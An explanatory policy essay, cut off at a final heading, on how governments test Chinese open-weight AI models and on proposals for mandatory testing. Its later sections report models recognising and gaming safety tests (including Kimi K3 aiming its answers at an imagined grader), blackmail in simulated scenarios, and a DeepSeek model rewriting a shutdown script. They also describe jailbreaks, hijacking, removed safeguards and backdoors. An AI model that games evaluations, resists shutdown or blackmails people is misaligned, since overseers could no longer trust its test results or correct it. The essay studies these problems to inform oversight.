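The US government tests Chinese models and publishes the results, but it has set no standard that they must pass. A poor result does not change whether a model can legally be downloaded, hosted or sold. The European Union imposes duties on foreign developers but leaves most of the testing to them. China has the firmest requirements, because a foreign company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass the same content tests as a domestic one.

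### How CAISI tests Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI also has to track the adoption of foreign models and the state of international AI competition.

CAISI doesn't need the Chinese developers' help to test their models. It usually downloads the published weights, runs them on its own servers and releases a report. Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, counted five such reports by August 2026 in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

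CAISI now publishes its reports much faster than it did at first. Remler saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in January 2025, but he says the results then sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first DeepSeek report that September. In 2026 it took three weeks to report on GLM-5.2 and, working with UK AISI, one week to report on Kimi K3.

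The K3 assessment took a week and came out a few days before anyone could run a private copy. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July but published the weights only on 27 July, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The testers therefore presumably used Moonshot's own service. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have held the weights back.

A bad report carries no penalty. The closest thing to one comes from CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. NIST says the agreement supports evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, the GSA's platform for giving agencies access to AI models. A poor result could keep a model off USAi, but private companies could still use the model.

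NIST is also writing guidance on how to run such tests. Its draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, for example to complete a laboratory task she could not have done alone. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's official replacement for "AI", which is also why CAISI's official name is now CAISSI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to adopt the new term.

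Foreign governments have some reason not to rely on CAISI alone. Besides testing models, CAISI has to protect American technology from what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its leadership may also change. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might get results published sooner, but it would bring the testers closer to the people who decide on restrictions.

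### How American developers volunteer theirs

American developers give US officials access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements for this access in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department turned into CAISI in June 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

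Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, covering pre-release testing and joint security research, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The news article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the announcement a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second route, run mainly by the security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps:

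1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold of hacking ability. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

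A developer can decline to take part at any point. The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and that the final version set the period at 30 days.

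The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued the licence demand that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The government could therefore still use other powers against a developer that volunteers for testing.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House does not plan to publish it. Companies can submit closed models for review, but the framework does not restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

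Under the order, the NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the secrecy prevents anyone outside the process from catching a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

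There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, but the reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A classified result also doesn't help a hospital in Brazil judge whether an American model is safe to use.

The US government therefore treats the two groups of models very differently:

| | American frontier models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| When officials test | Before release, if the developer agrees | Usually after release |
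| How they get the model | The developer provides it | They download it or use the developer's service |
| What they test | Hacking ability under the order, wider risks under the CAISI agreements | Ability and hacking and, in some reports, hijacking, misuse and political bias |
| Who learns the results | Mainly officials and the developer | Everyone |

Much of this difference has a practical cause. CAISI can't make Moonshot hand over an unreleased model, and a Chinese company that gave one to the NSA would probably be in serious trouble at home. But the arrangement distorts the public record. If CAISI finds a weakness in an unreleased American model, the developer can fix it before release, and the public may not hear of it. CAISI's findings about a Chinese model are published when people are already using it.

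Some critics think the arrangement favours Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a boost. An American company that takes part may delay a closed model by a month while a Chinese rival publishes its weights immediately. The delay is a real disadvantage, but the American company can avoid it by not taking part, and American developers of open models are just as free to publish.

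### Remler's plan to test, standardise and restrict

Remler wants the government to go much further, in three stages. In the first, CAISI would test Chinese models regularly and publish the results quickly. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for all of CAISI's work, including these tests.

NIST would then work with American developers on a standard for trustworthy models. The standard would cover jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Any model that passed would count as safe, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Remler says that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing.

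NIST already has the legal authority to issue such a standard, but not to make anyone follow it. Remler expects it to become binding gradually, as NIST's SP 800-171 did. That document began as guidance on protecting sensitive government information and is now a condition of defence contracts. Cloud companies would adopt the model standard first, to satisfy customers and their auditors, and federal purchasing rules would come later.

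The standard mainly targets companies that host models or build products on them, because American regulators have authority over them. These companies currently promise their customers very little. Microsoft is the only large provider that has claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". A hospital that rents a Chinese model through a well-known American cloud service may wrongly assume that somebody has checked it.

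Remler is also suspicious of the contracts between hosts and developers. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Customers might never see the terms of that agreement.

In the third stage, the Commerce Department would restrict some models through its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. The programme lets the department prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries if they pose an unacceptable security risk. The department could bar American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending prompts to their developers. Remler offers two precedents, which require very different evidence.

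The US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and the software had deep access to users' computers. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. If the department treated Moonshot the same way, it would have to show that the company has ties to Chinese security services, and a perfect score in CAISI's tests would not prevent a ban.

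The second precedent is the January 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, which covered a category of technology instead of one company. A similar rule for AI could use test results to decide which models to restrict and for which purposes. Of the two approaches, only this one would base trust on testing. A company could challenge either approach in court by arguing that freely published weights are "informational materials", which are exempt under the emergency-powers law behind the ICTS programme.

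Some items on Remler's list are harder to measure than others, although he treats them all as measurable. A tester can count successful jailbreaks and hijackings, but not the backdoors she has failed to find. A standard could require a search for backdoors, but a model that passed could still contain them.

American models will almost always pass the political criterion, which tests for alignment with a foreign adversary, because the US government decides which countries are its adversaries. Allied governments would probably find the standard more convincing if it treated political bias separately from security.

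It is too early to say that no Chinese model could pass, because that also depends on the pass mark, and Remler doesn't propose one. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, so it might pass a test limited to those. But all 13 frontier models in the hijacking contest that CAISI described would have failed a test that allowed no successful attacks.

### An assessment within 72 hours

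Remler had described the testing stage in more detail two months earlier in *Red Lines* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both proposals are Remler's, so they don't count as independent support for each other.

The report's main recommendation is that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment of each major Chinese release within 72 hours. Major releases would include new model families and significant upgrades, such as the one from R1 to R1-0528. CNAS wants CAISI to announce in advance which developers it will cover, and to include at least seven: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai.

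CAISI would develop a standard set of tests with the departments of Defense, Energy and State. At a minimum, the tests would cover hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Officials would receive any classified or confidential findings within 96 hours, and allies might see some of them. CNAS estimates the cost at $10–20 million a year. No new law is necessary, because NIST's founding statute already allows the work and the Commerce Secretary could make the deadline binding by directive.

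Under this recommendation, the results would inform public warnings from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, but a model that did badly would not be banned. CNAS also wants guidelines under which American hosts would publish their own test results before offering a model from a foreign adversary.

Three days is probably enough to test a model for jailbreaks, since FAR.AI's researchers broke DeepSeek V4's safeguards within a few hours. It could also be enough to run a fixed set of known hijacking attacks. Searching for new attacks on each model takes longer, and three days is far too short for a serious search for backdoors. CNAS accepts that the first results would be preliminary but argues that they would be better than none.

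The record supports CNAS's explanation for past delays. All three American assessments published by June 2026 appeared weeks or months after CAISI had finished the work, so a firm deadline would have helped even without faster tests. A deadline would help least when a developer publishes the weights at launch, because copies would already be circulating.

CNAS proposes leaving the most dangerous questions to a classified programme at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Staff there would test how well Chinese models help with military planning, autonomous hacking and the design of biological weapons, and prepare summaries the government could publish. This would fill a gap, since CAISI's published biology tests did not check whether the models' answers were correct.

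The Chinese magazine 文化纵横 published a translation of the CNAS report in September 2026. Its introduction argues that the various "security threats" in the report are ultimately a way to lobby the American state to suppress China. CNAS gives this view some support by describing its recommendations as complementary to measures that would "degrade" China's AI industry. CNAS's motives don't make the proposed tests invalid, but they are a good reason to let other countries repeat the tests.

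### Bills that would require testing

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. H.R. 9363, whose text the House Science Committee has published, would write much of CAISI's current work into law. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give CAISI a role in licensing private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to do the testing.

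*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes letting models from any country enter the American market once they pass a safety test. It points out that China already imposes its own tests on foreign developers, so Beijing could hardly call this requirement unreasonable.

| Proposal | Who tests | What they test | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI | American and foreign-adversary models, including security flaws | Nothing automatic, since its standards are voluntary |
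| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors certified by CAISI | Whether large developers obey rules on publishing their risk frameworks and reports | Evidence that the developer broke its disclosure duties |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Fines for releasing a model without taking part |
| Conditional market access | CAISI, private auditors or an industry body | Hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control | No access to the American market, or withdrawal from it |

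The last three need an Act of Congress, because no existing law lets CAISI demand a model or stop a release. H.R. 9363 would change less, since CAISI already does most of what the bill describes.

The thresholds in these proposals could miss the models that most worry US officials. The main duties in the Great American AI Act would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of that, yet it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

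The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as introduced, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate a model's training operations is to multiply six by the number of parameters it uses for each token and by the number of tokens it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models have probably used much more computation, and Kimi K3 is far larger than V3. But a developer can reach a given ability with less computation by training efficiently or by copying another model's answers, so a fixed computation threshold is a poor guide to danger. A threshold based on measured hacking ability, like the NSA's, avoids this problem, but officials have to test a model before they know whether the rule applies to it.

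American developers disagree about how much power the tester should have. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares two proposals from June 2026. OpenAI would require developers to let CAISI evaluate frontier models before release for risks such as hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but CAISI could not block a release. A developer could also go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

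Khan points out that OpenAI's version would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and equipment to test models on time. If CAISI missed its deadlines, companies would release models untested. Key terms such as "severe risk" are also not yet defined, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Anthropic's version would depend even more on accurate measurements, because a wrong result could keep a harmless product off the market.

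Neither proposal solves the problem of a developer that does no business in the United States. An American court can fine OpenAI but has much less power over a startup in Beijing that only uploads its model weights. In practice, a compulsory test of foreign models would have to apply to the American companies that host them or build products with them.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Making a model's weights available for download in Europe counts as putting it on the market, even if the download is free. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI therefore fall under the same rules, which have applied to new models since August 2025.

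Every developer must document its model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by simulating attempts at misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

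Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip the technical documentation and do not need a representative in the EU. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it does little for developers of strong Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3, at about a third of the 10^25 threshold, could have qualified. Kimi K3 might not qualify even if it fell below the threshold, because its licence requires larger commercial users to sign a separate agreement, and the Commission's guidelines don't treat such licences as open.

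A developer can avoid responsibility by clearly excluding the EU in its licence, as Tencent has done for several of its Hunyuan models. If a European company then sells a product that contains such a model, the Commission's guidelines make that company responsible as if it had developed the model. A small German software firm could therefore have to test a model whose training data it has never seen.

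Under the Act, unlike the American proposals, the developer does the testing and the Commission checks it. The law as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules do not set a maximum jailbreak rate or any other numerical pass mark.

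Most leading American developers also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how to comply. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. DeepSeek told Italian regulators that European law didn't apply to it, which suggests that some Chinese companies may resist. The Commission could still put pressure on European hosts and on any developer that sells a service in Europe.

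*EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure, and warned that running a model locally does not remove the need for testing, access controls and oversight. These tests can show whether a model suits an agency's own work and set-up, which a general US government assessment can't, but they don't decide whether anyone else in Europe may use it.

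### British tests and the White House's request

UK AISI relies on developers' cooperation and can't order a company to submit a model or stop a release. Until 2026 its published work dealt with American systems. CNAS complained in June that the institute had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. The institute then took part in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and ran its own tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December.

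The two institutes behind the joint assessment had already tested American models together before release. In September 2026, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies" and was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models.

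Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners. When UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, it compared the model with the older Mythos 5.

The American request is easy to defend if the review takes a few weeks and the British get the model before the public does, but much less reasonable if the public gets it first. Either way, Britain can now get China's best open-weight models more easily than some closed models from the United States, its closest ally. The same applies to India or Brazil, which can download Kimi K3 and test it without anyone's permission if they have the computers and staff.

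Few governments have both, so sharing the work would help. The testing institutes already have a forum for this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Remler counts ten member governments, including the United States, while CNAS counts eleven. Members exchange methods and have published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. The network cannot approve or restrict models, and China is not a member.

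CNAS considers the existing group too weak to deal with Chinese AI, partly because some members want good relations with both Washington and Beijing. It proposes a smaller group that would meet monthly, beginning with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. Within four months, the new group would start work on a common test procedure for Chinese models, coordinated publication of results and joint action against developers of concern. CNAS recommends dissolving the new group if it achieves nothing measurable in a year.

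A common procedure would be valuable because CAISI's and UK AISI's results are hard to compare when the two institutes use different tests. But if the group applied it only to Chinese models, a government choosing between Kimi and GPT would have no comparable results for GPT. Just Security also published a far more ambitious proposal for a neutral international agency that would test models from both countries, with China helping to write the standards. Its results might convince people in both Washington and Beijing. But setting up the agency would take years of negotiation, and neither government is likely to give it classified tests or unreleased models.

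All these plans depend on testers having access to Chinese models. Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a move away from open weights, according to CNAS. If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models, foreign testers would have to ask for the developers' cooperation or use paid accounts, which the developers can close at any time.

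## Would government testing reduce the risk, and how does it compare with other measures?

Government tests can help a company avoid a foreign model that is easy to hijack, but they can do little to stop a criminal from downloading one that is good at hacking. Supporters expect testing to give buyers facts for comparing models, give defenders time to prepare, and push developers to improve their models. There is some evidence for each benefit, but most of it is weak.

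### What published tests have achieved

Without outside tests, buyers depend on figures from developers, who tend to report the benchmarks on which their models do well. CAISI gives every model in a comparison the same tasks. A hospital that wanted an agent to sort its email could learn from CAISI's July 2026 report that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than DeepSeek V4. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin alone would not have helped the hospital choose between them.

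However, CAISI's warnings don't seem to have deterred many buyers. American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose steeply in the months after CAISI published its first DeepSeek report. The report may still have influenced cautious buyers such as banks, which OpenRouter's figures mostly don't cover.

Remler argues in Just Security that publishing results also matters because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and helps those who say there is nothing to worry about.

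The best example of a warning is the assessment of Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. In four days, a company can install overdue updates and close unused remote-access accounts, but it can't replace old equipment. Publishing before the release was also an exception. For example, UK AISI published its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five weeks after the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights.

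Tests of closed American models can give defenders a much longer warning. If only GPT-6 Astra can break into a certain kind of network today, a downloadable model may well be able to do so within a year, given the usual lag. This is a good reason to publish more about American models.

The clearest case of a developer fixing a fault after a published test comes from Anthropic, which wrote the test. Its researchers found that leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated situations. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but researchers found other worrying behaviour when they simulated a broader range of situations. This suggests that a developer can fix the faults one test covers and leave related ones in place.

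In 2025, CAISI found that a common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek did not respond quickly, since FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked on V4 nearly every time the following May. DeepSeek later updated the model and commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test the new version. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that safety had improved substantially since the April version. But when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

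In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) also reported that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier versions, though gaps remained. The group may have been Concordia, so this may not be a second confirmation.

Z.ai began publishing hacking scores a month after CAISI noted their absence. But timing alone doesn't show that outside criticism caused either company's changes. There is no clear case yet of a Chinese developer fixing a fault because a foreign government published it.

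### Developers out of reach

American and British testers can't order Moonshot to change or withhold a model, but their governments can act against companies that distribute or run a dangerous one. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that a US ban can cover both the platforms where users get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers where they run them. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, and he replies that governments also outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

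Copyright is an awkward example for him, since decades of enforcement haven't stopped people from copying films. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in a compressed format that uses half a byte for each, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But running the model takes powerful servers, which are harder to obtain and hide. A ban would therefore obstruct an amateur who rents computers from Amazon, but not a foreign intelligence service that has its own.

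MacCarthy recognises that foreign hosts are the larger gap in his plan. His solution is cooperation with China, which already helps the United States pursue scam centres that target Americans. He thinks requiring every model to pass a test before entering the American market would give Washington more bargaining power. The requirement might persuade Alibaba, which has a large cloud business to protect, but it would matter less to a developer that gives its weights away and earns little in America.

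### Altered copies and hidden backdoors

A test result applies to the version tested, and altering a model can change its behaviour drastically. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though this does not show that its instructions would have worked.

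MacCarthy says that the possibility of removing safeguards is no reason to exempt open-weight models from testing, because people can remove them from closed models too. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by training it on as few as ten examples. But OpenAI can at least inspect the examples that customers submit for training.

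Testers could improve the test by removing a model's refusals themselves and then measuring how much harm the model could help someone do. CAISI did not remove the refusals for GLM-5.2.

An ordinary buyer may download a copy of the model that differs from the one that passed the tests. Testers could publish a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number. The buyer's computer could then calculate the code for her copy and compare the two. But fingerprints identify only exact copies, so a company that trains the model further would have to repeat the important tests.

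A matching fingerprint offers no protection if the original developer planted a backdoor. War on the Rocks warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks and still contain a backdoor. It also cites a Protect AI scan that had found more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. Suspicious files are easier to detect than backdoors because a scanner can search for known kinds of harmful code. Testers should therefore list the hidden behaviour they looked for rather than declare a model free of backdoors.

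### Models that notice the test

In June 2026, Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It used a well-known Anthropic test that places a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

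*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on awareness, Claude 4.5 Opus nearly 80%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro far below both. Constantin says the models adjust their behaviour when they detect a test. Chow's account supports a more cautious conclusion, that models recognise some tests and could use this to pass them. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that a developer's own tests might then not reflect how a model behaves in real use.

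Differences in test awareness can distort comparisons between countries' models. Suppose two models both misbehave half the time when they suspect nothing, and always behave well when they recognise a test. If one recognises 80% of tests and the other 20%, the first will fail 10% of the time and the second 40%. A tester would conclude that the second was four times as dangerous, although the two would behave identically in real use. In Neo's results, the American model was more aware, so the distortion would favour it. Nobody has shown that this happened in CAISI's comparisons, but CAISI could check.

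Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks the situation isn't real may see no harm in misbehaving. In Concordia AI's tests, V4 Pro 0813 rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them. Concordia saw frequent signs of awareness on this benchmark and advises caution about the results.

Some models act as if they are being tested even when there is no test. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Kimi K3 on its benchmarks and examined 2,544 records of the model's work. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes constant references to a "grader", even in tasks that had none. K3 spent much of its effort guessing what answer the test's author wanted, which could raise its scores without making it more useful to a customer.

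The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which people use a model. Testers can also compare a model's behaviour in runs where it wrote that it suspected a test with its behaviour in runs where it didn't. If there is little difference, awareness probably didn't affect the result much. But this check misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

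### Choosing what to test, with few staff

Before testing a model, someone has to choose a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what access. Different threat models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable in every dangerous area than the best open-weight models but weakly protected against deliberate attacks. A government worried about skilled criminals should therefore be more concerned about a stronger model, while a company building a public chatbot should be concerned about V4's weak safeguards. Neither could judge its own risk from a single overall grade for V4.

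CAISI also can't test everything. SemiAnalysis's count averages about twelve Chinese releases a month. Most are minor versions, but even testing every flagship and major update would take more people. Remler says CAISI lacks the money for its current duties.

Private organisations could do some of the testing. Concordia's terms with DeepSeek protected its independence fairly well, but any tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. In 2026 the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on AI models, selected 20 organisations, including Concordia, for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside testers should have.

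Secrecy limits the value of the tests that governments run. MacCarthy complains that little is known about the US government's voluntary review of new models. He considers it voluntary in name only, since officials can threaten export controls against a company that refuses. ChinAI notes that China's CAICT anonymises most of its results. Testers could keep their questions secret and still publish the name of each model, the kind of attack, the number of attempts and the result.

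### The charge of protectionism

The US Commerce Department tests foreign models and also promotes American ones. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Secretary Lutnick said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. He added that the department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". Buyers in other countries could reasonably wonder whether he would have been as eager to announce that American models had done worse.

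In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI wrote that it had "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite". Committing in advance guards against picking only the tests that a rival fails. But the statement refers to tests of ability in 2026, not to the security tests that Lutnick had praised the year before. A tester can also commit in advance to questions that suit one side, for example by asking about Chinese Communist Party narratives and no other government's.

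Companies on both sides of the argument over restricting open-weight models have money at stake. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an anonymous source close to the Trump administration who claims that leading American AI developers or their allies lobby for a ban on these models every few months. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Microsoft rents out servers.

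*Regulate, Don't Ban*, an essay in Just Security, proposes letting any model into the American market once it passes a test. It says that treating only Chinese open models as too risky uses safety "as a smokescreen for protectionism". It notes that Anthropic, which wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, has also called for tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A common test would answer much of the protectionism objection, provided that American models that failed it faced the same consequences as Chinese ones.

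Remler proposes testing Chinese models jointly with allies, possibly including India and Poland, because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the results as American protectionism. The governments involved could all be biased against China, but it is less likely that they all have a stake in OpenAI's sales.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* reports that Chinese authorities have likewise told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow American surveillance. Anyone in Washington would want to see the evidence and know whether Chinese products had passed the same tests. Foreign buyers are equally entitled to ask CAISI for its evidence and whether American products have passed its tests.

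### What the other measures reach

Governments can also restrict foreign models without testing them, or reduce the damage that any model can do. These measures reach different dangers.

| Measure | Data sent to a foreign developer | Hijacked agents and hidden behaviour | Attackers who download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | No effect | Help buyers choose, but can miss backdoors | Give defenders a warning |
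| Procurement bans | Protect government data | Protect agencies from the banned models only | No effect |
| Disclosure rule | May make some companies switch | May make some companies switch | No effect |
| Entity List and sanctions | May make some companies switch | May make some companies switch | Might slow later models |
| Controls on chip exports | No effect | No effect | Slow later models |
| Stronger defences | Prevent some leaks | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |
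| Domestic open models | Offer an alternative | Help only if they are more secure | No help, and may add to the supply |

Several of these measures mostly protect people who would obey the rules anyway. They have no effect on criminals who have already downloaded a model, and criminal use of downloaded models is the danger that has grown fastest.

### Procurement bans and disclosure

The No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from buying or operating AI models from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi lead its sponsors in the House, according to PYMNTS. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools* (Jamison, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Senator Rick Scott had introduced it in the Senate. The bill does not appear to have become law, because the Department of Homeland Security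 issued its own order against DeepSeek in July 2026, which it probably would not have needed if the act were in force.

Congress has enacted a narrower ban in section 1532 of the defence act for 2026. The ban covers AI from DeepSeek, the hedge fund High-Flyer and companies associated with High-Flyer, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. It also covers AI from companies that appear on certain government lists or are subject to foreign influence. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025) reported that the bill prohibited intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek.

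According to the Institute for Law & AI, the same act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and drafts of the 2027 act also deal with AI procurement. Bans and tests can therefore complement each other, since a ban keeps out the companies the government distrusts most and tests help it choose among the rest.

Banning models by country of origin takes little time or money, but it excludes Chinese models that resist hijacking and allows American ones that don't. State bans, such as Virginia's, have the same weakness. Agencies also have to know which models they are using. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story, reports that a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

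Reuters reported on a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed it by November 2026, hoping to discourage such use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea. He and another committee chairman had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese AI.

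A customer who read such a notice would learn very little about her risk. A notice saying "we use Qwen" could lead an Airbnb customer to think her messages go to China, when Airbnb uses American hosting providers. Remler, who supports restrictions on Chinese models, thinks labels would be meaningless without public test results.

A more useful notice would name the model and the company hosting it, and link to the model's test results, whatever country the model came from. The planned rule would give companies a reason to replace a Chinese model with an American one without checking whether the new model was more secure.

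### The Entity List and export controls

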